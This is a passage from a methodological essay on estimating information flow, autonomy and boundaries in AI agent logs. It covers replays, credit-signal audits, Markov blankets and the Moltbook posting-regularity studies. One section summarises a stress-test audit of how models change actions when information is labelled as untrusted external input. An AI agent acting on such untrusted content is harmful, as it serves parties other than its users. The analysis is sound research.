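Most analysts will have to pool sessions, and pooling can create false flow. Suppose all sessions are equally long and the source and target streams are independent within each one. Half the sessions are busy, with 20 source events and 20 target events an hour, and half are quiet, with two of each. A recent source event suggests a busy session, so it helps predict the target. If the source's past fully reveals the type of session and the estimate ignores the target's own past, the false flow is 0.39 nats per target event. It shrinks as the estimate includes more of the target's past, which also shows how busy the session is. The surrogates keep this shared pace if source histories are exchanged only between moments from the same session, or at least the same user.

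Averaging separate estimates from many short sessions avoids the mixing but not the bias. Including more sessions makes the average more precise, but if the estimates are all too high, the average will be too. Subtracting each session's surrogate average from its estimate removes much of the bias, provided the surrogates preserve the right links.

Pooled events are not independent evidence either. In experiments with several copies of one agent, copies in the same run share an evolving history and affect each other's outcomes, so *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) treats the run, not the agent, as the independent unit. Ten runs with twenty agents each therefore provide ten independent cases, not 200. To see how much a transfer entropy estimate varies, an analyst can draw whole runs at random, with replacement, and recompute the estimate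 each time. Drawing single events would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

### Changes during a run

An agent's behaviour can also change within a run. For example, an agent and its user may both speed up in the second half of a session because a deadline is near. Local permutation may then give a late event a source history from the first half. The surrogates lose the shared change of pace, so the test can falsely detect flow from one to the other. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about this problem in groups of agents whose behaviour shifts during training.

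An analyst can limit each exchange to a window of nearby times, or treat the stage of the session as another driver. Both remedies leave fewer moments to choose from, so the matches are less similar. The window also has to be longer than the effect. If the calendar agent reacts within three minutes, a two-hour window is long enough, but it contains only about four heartbeats, fewer than the ten matches that Shorten and colleagues used.

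### Drivers that the log hides

Local permutation can preserve the link to a driver only if the analyst has identified that driver. Some drivers are mislabelled in the log, such as heartbeats that reach the model as user messages. *TraceDance* reports that people wrote only 30.8 per cent of the input turns in OpenClaw sessions, against 74.8 per cent in Claude Code. The agent programs generated the rest, including heartbeats, system reminders and skill instructions. Unless the analyst separates these turns from the ones people wrote, there is no heartbeat series to add to the formula.

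Unlogged shared inputs can also create false flow. If two agents watch the same news feed through a tool that does not log its polls, the faster agent's posts will predict the slower agent's, and no surrogate built from the log can reveal the feed.

A shared prompt that never changes has no uncertainty, so adding it to the formula changes nothing, but it does make both agents react to the same input in the same way. If two copies of one model with one prompt read the same article, they will write similar comments, and the earlier comment could predict the later one under a language-model measure of content. The log therefore has to include the article, since it drives both comments. A prompt that an operator edits during the log is also a driver, and the log should record the time of each edit.

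### Changing one event and replaying the run

An experiment can separate real flow from a shared schedule when the log alone can't. If the analyst decides at random when to change an input, no schedule can explain a difference that follows the change. The simplest experiment is a replay, in which the analyst restores the agent and its environment to their state just before an event, alters that event, and lets the agent continue. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the analyst has to replay both the altered and unaltered versions several times and compare the results.

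The whole environment must return to the same state, including files, databases and memory as well as the conversation. A test bench allows this, but a live service usually does not. Recorded tool results can replace the service until the agent makes a call that did not occur in the original run.

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) examines whether a model's internal activations show which tool calls depend on which earlier outputs. The agent, based on Qwen3-32B, handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop. For a small alteration, Sun and Kazakov swapped an identifier in a tool's output for another valid one and reran the agent, which gave 103 pairs of runs. For a large one, they replaced a tool's response with an empty result. The decoded dependencies hardly changed after a swap, with a shift of 0.06 standard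 deviations, but changed clearly after an empty result, with a shift of 0.87.

Only 32 of Sun and Kazakov's 120 swaps hit a field that a later call would have used. If a replay shows no change, the agent may have ignored the event, or the swap may have changed a detail it did not need. Sun and Kazakov also note that a swapped value can make an agent change its plan. To avoid this, they ran 185 paired replays on other tasks with the later calls fixed to a reference sequence. For information flow, letting the agent continue freely measures the full effect of the event, including any change of plan, while fixing the later calls measures only the effect on the model's internal state.

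### Changing only the timing

A delay tests the timing part of the flow. For the two heartbeat agents, the analyst could delay a random half of the inbox agent's starts by one minute. If the calendar agent follows the inbox agent, its starts will come a minute later in those cases. If both agents follow the heartbeat, the calendar agent's starts won't change. With the ten-second variation in the example, ten delayed and ten normal wake-ups would give a standard error of about 4.5 seconds for the difference, well below the one-minute shift. Twenty wake-ups take ten hours, while collecting 50,000 would take years.

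The same method works when the delay is added to a tool result. If the agent's next call comes later by exactly that delay, the agent waits for the result, though it may still choose the same call. If its choice also changes, elapsed time affects its decisions, perhaps through a timestamp in its context. The delay should stay below any time limit, because a timeout error would change the result's content as well as its timing.

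Shuffling waiting times separates the effect of timing from that of order. The analyst keeps the events in order, shuffles the gaps between them, and replays the run with the new timestamps in the agent's context. Gaps should be swapped only with others of the same kind, because a file read would not plausibly take three hours, as a wait for a user might. If the agent's actions differ no more than they do between replays with the original timestamps, counting steps instead of using clock time loses little information about that agent's decisions.

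Shuffling can also show how much an estimate from a log depends on timing. For the "ok" agent, shuffling all the gaps would scatter its one-minute delays among the ten-minute waits for messages. The estimated flow would fall, though not to zero, because each reply would still come after its message.

### An audit of credit signals in ALFWorld

Replays are also inexact measurements. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) used them to check credit signals, the scores that developers use to train agents on individual steps. These scores are meant to show how much each step contributed to the final result. One kind comes from another language model that judges the step. Another compares the probability that the agent's model assigns to an action with and without information about how the run ended. Like transfer entropy, credit signals use recorded behaviour to infer which events mattered.

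The test environment was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out tasks through text commands. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B completed 50 runs. At each step, the program replayed the agent's original action and four others the model itself might have chosen. It replayed each action at least three times, continuing to the end of the task each time. The effect of a step was the difference in success rate between the original action and the alternatives.

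Of 2,034 turns, 1,768 had four such alternatives. At the rest, the model repeated its choice too consistently to supply them, so the method could not measure an effect. Replays showed a non-zero effect at 30.5 per cent of the measured turns. The other measured turns may also have mattered, because a small number of replays can detect only large effects. If an action fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Sixteen failures out of sixteen would lower that limit to 17 per cent.

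The first version of the paper concluded that none of the signals identified the steps that mattered better than chance. Within runs, the median rank correlation with the replay results was 0.02 for the probability-based signal and 0.11 for the judge, and neither was distinguishable from its own scores in shuffled order. However, the judge agreed with the replays on whether a step helped or hurt in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the probability-based signal.

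The revised version is more cautious, partly because Zhang also tested the replays against each other. The effects measured in two independent sets, with 27,520 replays of 172 turns in total, had an ordinary correlation of 0.736 but a rank correlation of only 0.330. A few large effects can produce a high ordinary correlation even when the order of the many small ones is unreliable. The revised paper describes the judge's scores as modestly aligned with the replays. It also reports that trying another action at steps chosen by score raised success by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action. The gain compared with steps chosen at random was 3.3 points, and the data were inconclusive about whether it was real.

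These results come from one small model in one simulated environment. They suggest that an analyst with a limited budget should replay a few events many times, such as those behind the largest estimated flows, rather than every event a few times. A ranking based on only a few replays per event may change if the replays are repeated.

### An audit of source labels

Some interventions don't require continuing the run. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested how open-weight models choose their next action when only the stated source of a piece of information changes. It used 450 tasks, each with eight pieces of context, such as the user's goal, current records, old memory and outside notes. Each pair of prompts contained the same proposition, labeled in one as coming from a trusted current source and in the other as coming from an untrusted external one.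 The task, wording and position stayed the same, so a consistent difference in the model's action must come from the label.

The two labels led to different actions in 5.4 per cent of cases when the proposition competed with the correct action, for instance by naming another recipient for an email, and in 1.7 per cent when it supported the correct action. The models therefore responded to the labels, but the figures do not show how often they should have, because a different action could be a correction or a new error.

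The audit also removed evidence in two steps, first one piece of trusted information and then the untrusted alternatives. In 2.4 per cent of comparisons (interval 2.1 to 3.0), the model was right with the full context, wrong after the first step and right again after the second. In these cases, the untrusted information affected the choice only when the trusted information was missing. A log of successful runs would not show this influence, because the agent's action never changed.

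The tasks are a stress test, so the rates do not estimate how often deployed agents make such errors. The labels were also plain text in the prompt, whereas a deployed agent learns where information came from by how it arrives, such as through a particular tool. The design could work on real logs if the analyst can reconstruct the exact prompt behind an action. The analyst could then change one message's sender, or remove the message, and generate the next action again. This measures the effect on a single decision, but not on later steps or on when the agent acts.

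## How the choice changes autonomy and boundary verdicts

A replay shows whether one input changed one decision. An operator may also want to know how much an agent determines its own future, and which parts of the system (the model, its context, its memory files, its tools) belong to the agent. Researchers in artificial life and theoretical biology have proposed information measures for both. These measures compare a state with the state one step later, so their results depend on the length of a step. The examples below show by how much, using values calculated from stated rules rather than data from real agents.

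### Measures of autonomy

Let Sₙ be the state of a system at step n and Eₙ the state of its environment. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed two measures for opposite situations:

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ)

Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

A* is the information that a system's present state gives about its next state. It suits a system with full control over its environment, because that system produces any regularity it meets there. Aₘ is the information that the present state adds when the environment's recent states are already known. It suits a system that can't influence its environment. For example, the state of a program that displays whether an office is open is easy to predict, but only because the office keeps regular hours. A* counts that regularity toward the program's autonomy, and Aₘ excludes it.

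Because an agent and its users influence each other, the correlations between them do not show which side caused them. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues define a causal version of the measure for this case, but it requires knowing how the parts interact. It still has a problem with what they call synergetic interactions, where system and environment jointly determine the next state and neither predicts it alone.

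Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use the same two quantities to look for individuals in biology, such as cells or ant colonies, without assuming in advance where one ends. They add a third quantity for what flows in from outside:

nC = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Eₙ | Sₙ)

nC is the transfer entropy from environment to system with one step of history on each side. A system is informationally closed when nC is zero. A* and nC add up to the total information that the present states of system and environment together give about the system's next state, so for a given total, more self-prediction (A*) means less inflow (nC).

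In the later version of the theory, *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) treats A* and A₀ (written as A) as measures of two forms of individuality. A high A* marks an organism, which carries much of the information it needs about its surroundings, while a high A marks a colony, which regulates itself through constant interaction with its surroundings. Both measures include the information that only the system holds. A* also includes information that the system and environment each hold, and A includes information that exists only in their combination.

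None of these formulas contains a duration. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, assumes discrete time for simplicity and notes that only some of the measures might extend beyond it. Krakauer and colleagues call the choice of time scale "instrumentally critical", because at very short or very long scales an analyst is unlikely to see the regularities that the measures need. They don't expect to know the right scale in advance, and they think a scale gains support if it helps to identify an individual.

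The choice of timescale hardly arises in simulations with a built-in step. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, measured A* and A₀ for agents that learn by trial and error. One agent collected food on a five-by-five grid, and each step was one move or a pause. The researchers paused learning for each measurement to keep the agent's rules fixed, and calculated how often each combination of present state, environment and next state occurred. The same calculation would work on a deployed agent's log, but the analyst would have to decide when one state ends and the next begins.

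### A flag that only messages can change

Suppose an agent keeps a flag in memory that shows whether a server is up or down. A monitoring service sends a message whenever the status changes, which happens at random, six times an hour on average. The message indicates only that the status has changed, and the agent flips the flag at once. Nothing else affects the flag. Over a long log it is "up" half the time, so its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

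An analyst who reads the flag at regular intervals will find it changed if an odd number of messages arrived in between. If μ is the average number of messages per interval, the probability of an odd number is:

q = (1 − e^(−2μ)) / 2

At one-minute intervals, μ is 0.1 and q is 9.1 per cent. The remaining uncertainty about the next reading is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q, which is 0.30 nats. Subtracting this from 0.69 nats gives a self-prediction A* of 0.39 nats.

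For the inflow nC, Eₙ must include the messages that arrive between reading n and reading n + 1, because the flag reacts to them immediately. The strict rule for transfer entropy, which counts only messages from earlier intervals, would give zero inflow at every width, because past messages do not help predict when the next one will arrive.

| Reading the flag | Chance of a change | Self-prediction A* (nats) | Inflow nC (nats) |
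|---|---|---|---|
| Every second | 0.17% | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Every minute | 9.1% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Every ten minutes | 43% | 0.009 | 0.68 |
| Every hour | 50% | practically 0 | 0.69 |
| After each message | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |

The same flag appears to determine itself almost completely when read every second and not at all when read every hour. The high value at one second reflects persistence, because any state that changes rarely looks self-determined when it is read often enough.

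The last row gives the full 0.69 nats for a different reason. Each message flips the flag, so the flag's past predicts its next value with certainty. The inflow is zero because a message occurs at every step, and a variable that never changes can't improve a prediction. An analyst would conclude that the flag is closed to its environment, even though every change came from outside.

Counting irrelevant events changes the result again. Suppose the log also contains two heartbeats an hour, which don't change the flag, and the analyst reads the flag after every event. Three-quarters of the events are now messages. Self-prediction falls from 0.69 to 0.13 nats and inflow rises from zero to 0.56 nats, although the flag works as before.

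Switching to the other autonomy measure, A₀, doesn't help. It is 0.69 nats in all five rows, because the flag's earlier value and the messages between two readings together determine its later value. The clock-time rows are examples of the synergetic case, in which neither the flag's earlier value nor the messages alone are enough. Krakauer and colleagues give the exclusive-or function as the standard example of this case, and a flag that flips on each message computes that function. On their 2020 definitions, the flag would be a colony and not an organism if read every hour. If read after every message, it would score equally high as a colony and as an organism.

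Causal measures replace observation with intervention. To compute effective information, a causal measure that Albantakis describes, the analyst sets the system to each of its possible states with equal probability and measures how well that state predicts the next one. The result therefore doesn't depend on how often the system visited each state on its own. The flag already spends half its time in each state, so the result at one minute is again 0.39 nats. An intervention can show how the flag affects its own future state, but the analyst still has to choose how long after the intervention to measure that state.

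Dividing by the interval width makes transfer entropy values comparable, but it doesn't do the same for A*, because A* is the information shared by two snapshots, not an amount that builds up over time. Dividing A* would give 23 nats an hour at one-minute readings and about 2,450 at one-second readings, and the figure would grow without limit as the interval shrank.

### Whether memory counts as autonomy

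Bertschinger's research report (2009), also titled *Autonomy*, found a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. This raises the question of whether remembering information from the environment counts toward an agent's autonomy. With Aₘ, the answer depends on how much of the environment's past the analyst includes.

A second flag stores the yes or no in the latest message, and messages again arrive six times an hour. If the included history contains at least one message, the latest one determines the flag, and the flag's own past adds nothing. If it contains none, only the flag's past predicts its value, and it adds the full 0.69 nats. The flag's autonomy is therefore 0.69 nats times the probability that the history contains no message, which gives 0.25 nats for a history of ten minutes and 0.002 for an hour. With ten steps of history, the flag is partly autonomous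 at one-minute steps, where the history covers ten minutes, and wholly dependent at hourly steps, where it covers ten hours.

Albantakis found a similar effect in simulated agents that had very small neural networks and evolved to follow a path. When measured with four steps of history, agents whose task required them to learn what a signal meant had about 1 bit of autonomy, and agents with a simpler task had about none. Albantakis suspects that the bit is memory of the environment and might converge to zero with a longer history, leaving only the random noise within the system. But the server flag's messages report only changes, so A stays at 0.69 unless the history reaches back to a known starting value.

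### Which side dominates

Another way to judge an agent's independence is to compare the information flow in each direction. Suppose an event-based estimate gives 4 nats an hour from agent to environment and 3 nats an hour from environment to agent. The log contains 40 environment events and 10 agent events an hour.

| Unit | Agent to environment (nats) | Environment to agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|
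| Per hour | 4 | 3 |
| Per event of the target | 4/40 = 0.1 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| Per event of either kind | 4/50 = 0.08 | 3/50 = 0.06 |

Per hour, more information flows from the agent to the environment than the other way. Per target event, the flow from the environment to the agent is three times as large as the reverse, because the flow into the environment is spread over four times as many events. All the figures come from one estimate on one log. The hourly rate gives the total flow over a stretch of work. An analyst who wants to know how strongly a typical action of the agent depends on what came before it needs the value per target event.

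The verdict reverses whenever the side with more events also has the larger hourly flow and the ratio of events exceeds the ratio of flows. Here the event ratio is 4 and the flow ratio is 1.33. Logging conventions can cause a reversal. If a program records a tool's output as a series of partial results, the environment's event count rises and the flow per environment event falls, even though the agent did nothing differently. Dividing the flows in both directions by the same number prevents a reversal, as the last row shows. Empowerment and plasticity, defined for an agent and environment that take turns, have this property when both cover the same steps.

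Equal intervals can also favour one direction of flow before any division. Suppose the agent reacts to a message after six seconds on average and the person after five minutes, with exponentially distributed delays in both cases. By the formula given for replies that share an interval with their message, one-minute intervals place 91 per cent of the person's reactions in a later interval than the message that caused them, but only 10 per cent of the agent's. The estimate then misses most of the flow into the agent and little of the flow out of it, so the agent can look dominant mainly because it reacts faster.

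### Enlarging the system until prediction stops improving

Every measure so far takes the boundary between system and environment as given, but Krakauer and colleagues propose using the same quantities to find it. The analyst starts with a few variables as the system, moves variables into it from the environment one at a time, and checks whether each addition makes the system a better predictor of its own future. The individual is the largest set that no further addition improves. In their example of an organism, adding metabolism and behaviour to the motor system makes its future much easier to predict, while adding a second animal's limbs probably doesn't.

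Let ΔS be the variable that moves inside. Self-prediction then changes to:

A*′ = A* + I(ΔSₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Sₙ₊₁) + I(Sₙ₊₁, ΔSₙ₊₁ ; ΔSₙ | Sₙ)

Neither added term can be negative, so self-prediction never falls as the system grows. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the measures alone can't locate a precise boundary and that an analyst would need to penalize size. They aimed to offer different views of individuality, not to find the best partition, and they leave a working algorithm to later research.

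The rule also has to exclude variables that are merely stable. Suppose an unrelated machine stays in one of two states for weeks at a time. Adding it to the system raises self-prediction by almost 0.69 nats, because the machine's current state predicts its next one. Krakauer and colleagues therefore treat an addition as justified if self-prediction rises while inflow falls. The unrelated machine fails this test because the agent never received any information from it, so adding it doesn't reduce inflow.

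*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to simulated populations of species, with a stricter rule. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its future better than any of its parts and if adding any more species makes the prediction worse. This requires a score that can fall when the group grows, and plain A* never falls.

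The search for a boundary grows quickly with the number of variables. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is 1,022 for ten variables and over a million for twenty. It also describes the proposal by Krakauer and colleagues as prediction at a particular time horizon, so an analyst who is unsure of the horizon has to repeat the search for each candidate horizon.

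### A notes file between sessions

A scheduled agent runs once a day and starts each session with an empty context. Its first action is to read a notes file that names its current plan, A or B. It then works until the twentieth step. As the session closes, the agent writes the next day's plan to the file. In one session out of twenty, the user has asked for a change, so the new plan differs from the current one. Both plans are equally common in the long run. The analyst wants to know whether the notes file is part of the agent.

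| When the analyst samples | A* of the context alone (nats) | A* of context and notes file (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Every step within a session, once the agent has read the file | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Every step, across sessions | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Once a session, just after the wipe | 0 | 0.49 |
| Once a session, just before the agent rewrites the file | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Within a session, the context already contains the plan, so the file adds nothing to the prediction. The enlarging rule therefore leaves the file outside the agent's boundary, like the other material the agent reads.

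Just after the wipe, the context is always empty, so it carries nothing from one day to the next and its self-prediction is zero. The file carries the plan, which changes one time in twenty. That leaves 0.20 nats of uncertainty, so today's file gives 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 nats of information about tomorrow's. The file is the only link to the past, so it falls inside the agent's boundary.

Counting every step across sessions gives a result in between. The file matters at only two of the twenty steps in each cycle. At the first step, it supplies the plan that the context lacks, which contributes 0.69 nats. At the last step, the old plan in the context helps predict what the agent will write to the file, which adds 0.49 nats. The average over the cycle is 0.06 nats per step. With a penalty of, say, 0.1 nats for each added variable, the file would fall outside the boundary in this row but inside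 it in the row for samples taken after the wipe.

The last two rows have the same sampling frequency but different verdicts. In the last row, sampling happens just before the agent rewrites the file, when the context holds the current plan. That context carries 0.49 nats of information about the next day's context, even though the program wipes it in between. The plan reaches the next session only through the file. Because the file and context agree at the moment of sampling, adding the file doesn't improve the prediction, so the rule excludes the file, the only component that keeps the agent on its plan. "Once per session" is therefore an incomplete time base unless it specifies the point in the session.

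When every step is counted, the inflow test supports including the file inside the boundary, because doing so lowers inflow. It turns 0.035 nats per step of reading into internal traffic and adds 0.010 of new inflow, from the user's requests to change the plan. Just after the wipe, including the file raises inflow from zero to 0.20 nats, because the empty context has no inflow to lose and the file brings the user's requests with it. The test would then reject the file, even though it is the only component that retains any information.

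Deleting the file before one session and leaving it in place before another would show whether the agent relies on it to keep track of the plan. But a deletion in the middle of a session would have no effect until the next day, so an analyst who stopped the replay at the end of that session would find no dependence.

### Blankets

A Markov blanket draws the boundary in another way. It is a set of variables B that screens the inside off from the outside, so that once the analyst knows B, neither side gives further information about the other:

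p(inside, outside | B) = p(inside | B) p(outside | B)

For an AI agent, the natural candidates for a Markov blanket are the incoming messages and tool results and the outgoing replies and tool calls. In the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how living things maintain themselves, a Markov blanket separates an organism from its surroundings. Albantakis notes that the sensors and motors of the simulated agents form a Markov blanket in the ordinary causal sense but not in Friston's, because the networks do not organise themselves. An AI agent's inputs and outputs would presumably also be a blanket in the ordinary sense.

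The server flag shows how the time step affects such a boundary. Suppose the server's status changes, a message arrives a tenth of a second later, and the flag flips a tenth of a second after that. In steps of a tenth of a second, the message separates the server's status from the flag. The status doesn't help predict the flag's next value if the analyst already knows the flag's present value and whether a message has just arrived.

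Now the analyst uses wider intervals, with the usual coding of ones and zeros for the messages. The server and the flag change within the same interval and agree at the end of it. If exactly one message arrived, the code and the earlier status explain this agreement. If the interval contains several, the code is still 1, the analyst can't tell whether the status changed an odd or even number of times, and the server's status reveals the flag's value directly. The dependence that the code fails to screen off is:

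I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Xₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Xₙ, Mₙ)

Here S is the flag, X is the server's status and M is the code for messages in the interval. The value is 0.02 nats at one-minute intervals, 0.39 at ten minutes and 0.69, the largest possible value, at one hour. Nearly every one-hour interval contains a message, so the code is almost constant, and conditioning on it removes almost none of the dependence between the server and the flag. An analyst who trusted the hourly data would conclude that the server and the flag have a direct connection that bypasses the messages, and might move the boundary outward to include the server in the agent.

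Recording the number of messages would fix this example, because the count shows whether it was odd or even. If the agent could also restart the server, the count wouldn't be enough, because the final status would depend on the order of messages and restarts, which the interval discards. Step counts keep that order, but they lose the order of a model call and the results of the tools it launches when one step includes both.

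Causal blankets, a newer construction, replace the present inputs and outputs with two summaries of the past. One holds whatever in the environment's past affects predictions of the agent's future, and the other holds whatever in the agent's past affects predictions of the environment's future. For the second flag, which stores the yes or no in the latest message, the first summary is just that message's content, however long ago it arrived. Causal blankets therefore capture old inputs that still matter, which ordinary blankets may miss.

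The theory works in discrete time and finds such summaries for any two interacting parts, so finding them doesn't show that either part is an agent. A further measure quantifies how well the pair fits the description of an agent that perceives and acts. The time step affects this measure too, because a summary of earlier steps can't account for a dependence that arises within the current one. At hourly intervals, the server and the flag always change together within a step.

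### The dispute over frames

Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, is relative to a reference frame. They argue that properties earlier writers considered essential to agency, including having a boundary and being the source of one's own actions, depend on the observer's choices. On this view, an analyst who puts the notes file inside the agent and one who leaves it outside can both be right, as long as each states the frame. The examples above suggest that this statement should include the time base as well as the list of variables.

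An opposing position holds that one scale is better than the others because prediction works best there. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (Balduzzi, 2011) observes that many natural processes have characteristic scales in space and time. It presents tools to identify which coarse descriptions of a simple simulated world express its dynamics well and which do so badly, and it counts a process as emergent if a coarser description expresses it better. Applied to agents, this view would make the right time base a property of the agent for the analyst to discover. Krakauer and colleagues similarly expect a time scale to gain support from the individual it helps to identify.

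This position requires a unit for comparing scales, and for the server flag the choice of unit reverses the ranking. Inflow per step is lowest with one-second readings, at 0.01 nats, and highest with hourly ones. Inflow per hour falls as the interval widens, from 44 nats at one second to 18 at one minute, 4.1 at ten minutes and 0.69 at one hour. An analyst looking for the scale at which the flag is most closed will therefore choose the narrowest interval when measuring inflow per step and the widest when measuring it per hour. Counting by messages gives an inflow of zero, lower than either, but it is the least informative of the three descriptions.

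Comparing self-prediction across scales has a related weakness, since it favours scales at which the state rarely changes. A defender of the privileged scale can reply that a prediction should count only if it beats the guess that nothing will change. For the flag, that guess is right 99.8 per cent of the time at one second, and the flag's past can't improve on it at any width, because the messages arrive at random. The corrected test therefore gives no privileged scale for the flag, which seems right. It would give one for an agent that acts at every half-hourly heartbeat, because the time since the last heartbeat predicts the next action. But most agents would have several, because tools, users and schedulers run at different speeds.

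The continuous-time rate can't settle the matter either. For the server flag, the flow from messages to flips is infinite, as with any fixed delay. Self-prediction also becomes uninformative as the step shrinks, because it approaches 0.69 nats for any two-state flag that changes rarely and spends equal time in each state.

Critics can object that if verdicts depend on the frame, any verdict is possible. A developer who wanted to show that an agent's memory is closed to outside influence could read the flag after each message and report zero inflow. Stating the frame would make that report honest but not informative. The better reply is that some facts hold in every frame. For example, a message flips the flag, and deleting the notes file changes the plan in the next session but not in the current one. A frame that hides such facts is a poor choice for an operator who wants to know what could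 influence the agent. The frame therefore has to be chosen to suit the operator's question, because the measures can't determine it.

Krakauer and colleagues allow individuals to be nested, as cells are within bodies, so conflicting boundaries can be accepted without being arbitrary. The context could then be an individual that lasts one session, inside a larger one that includes both the context and the notes file and lasts for months. This works well for the notes file but helps less with the last two rows of the table, where both analyses sample once a session and still disagree.

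Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, objects to drawing the boundary one time step at a time. Methods that do this find structures at each step, then have to decide which structures at successive steps are the same thing. This usually works until two similar structures collide or overlap. Biehl includes Friston's Markov blanket, in the version then current, among these methods. The alternative is to test patterns that extend over time, and to accept one as an entity if each of its parts makes every other part more probable. For the scheduled agent, one such pattern could run from Monday's context through the file to Tuesday's context, so the analyst would not have to decide whether the file is inside "now". Biehl concedes that the computation is infeasible for large systems without significant approximations. The method also assumes discrete steps, which the analyst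 still has to choose.

Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, also doubt that correlations over time can separate a system from its environment, and use perturbations instead. They cut connections in a simulated network of very many units, replaced the lost signals with noise, and measured how far the network's behaviour departed from normal. The result depended on how many updates they waited, and in some cases it appeared to grow without limit. In some examples, a single value was less informative than how the value changed with scale. An analyst can examine this kind of change in an agent by plotting a measure against the step length. For the server flag, self-prediction drops from 0.68 nats at one second to 0.39 at one minute and 0.009 at ten minutes, which is the average gap between messages. The curve therefore shows roughly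 how long the flag keeps its value before the environment changes it.

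## Timing-based autonomy verdicts on agents in use: the Moltbook studies

Moltbook, a Reddit-like online forum that admits only AI agents as members, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents had posted announcements of a new religion, speculation about machine consciousness and declarations that humanity was obsolete, and many commentators took these posts as signs of independent machine behaviour. Researchers then tried to establish which agents had acted on their own, judging by how regularly each agent posted rather than by information flow. The public data would hardly allow a flow estimate, because they include the agents' posts and comments but not the private instructions people gave the agents.

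10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook's agents as "not fully autonomous" because people write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It adds that a person can also use a program to post through an agent's account. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) recounts that the security company Wiz found the forum's database unprotected, with about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

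### A test based on regular posting

OpenClaw, the framework behind most Moltbook agents, wakes them at set intervals with a heartbeat. Li reasons that an agent left to its heartbeat will post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt an agent at any time, which makes the gaps between posts irregular. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts divided by the mean gap. It is zero if all gaps are equal and close to 1 if an author posts at random times. Li counts authors below 0.5 as autonomous and authors above 1.0 as human-influenced, and treats the range between as ambiguous.

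This test works only in clock time. If each post advances the step count by one, every gap between posts is one step, so every agent scores zero.

The score also doesn't measure what an agent responds to. The "ok" agent's replies form a Poisson process, so its coefficient of variation is 1, on the border of the human-influenced range. An agent that ignored its messages and posted on a random timer would also score 1. The transfer entropy from messages to posts is 2.37 nats per reply for the "ok" agent and zero for the agent with the timer.

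Agents that post automatically can also have a high coefficient of variation. The next table gives this value for six posting patterns, calculated from their rules. No person prompts any of these posts.

| Posting pattern | Coefficient of variation | Verdict by Li's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Every four hours, day and night | 0 | Autonomous |
| Every four hours from 08:00 to 20:00 | 0.58 | Ambiguous |
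| Wakes every four hours, posts half the time at random | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Every four hours for 11.5 days, with one 44-hour outage | 1.10 | Human-influenced |
| Every four hours for five days, then every half hour for five | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| Every half hour from 08:00 to 20:00 | 2.35 | Human-influenced |

The third pattern probably matters most, because Moltbook agents decide at each heartbeat whether to post. If an agent posts with probability p each time it wakes, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only when it has something to add will usually score 0.5 or higher.

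### Two versions of the study

Li published two versions five days apart, with very different results.

| | 7 February 2026 | 12 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Ten days | Fourteen days |
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Minimum posts per author | 3 | 5 |
| Authors classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Ambiguous | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

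Li attributes the shift to excluding comments, which had made some authors look more regular, and to using a longer period, which reveals irregularity that a short one hides. However, the earlier version's method section already describes only gaps between posts. Li also estimates that the longer period lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, while authors who joined later raised it by 4.6. These effects nearly cancel, so they cannot explain the 11.2-point fall.

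The 7 February version counted 2,069 autonomous authors, and the 12 February version counts 629 for what appears to be the same ten days. The new rules probably explain most of the drop.

The minimum number of posts is one of the rules that changed, and it has a large effect. An author with three posts has only two gaps, a and b, and the coefficient of variation is:

√2 × |a − b| / (a + b)

An author with three posts has only two gaps between posts. The coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of two gaps can't exceed √2, or about 1.41, so no such author could fall in Li's most irregular category, which starts at 2.0. This limit assumes the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of gaps. If the analysis divided by the number of gaps instead, the limit would be 1, and no author with three posts could count as human-influenced. Li does not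 specify the formula.

Two gaps are also weak evidence of an author's habits. For someone who posts at purely random times, |a − b| / (a + b) is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so about 35 per cent of such authors would count as autonomous and 29 per cent as human-influenced. With four gaps, the minimum in the later version, about 13 per cent would still count as autonomous. The error shrinks as authors post more, so its effect on Li's totals depends on how many authors were close to the minimum.

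The 12 February version also applies the test to windows of about three days:

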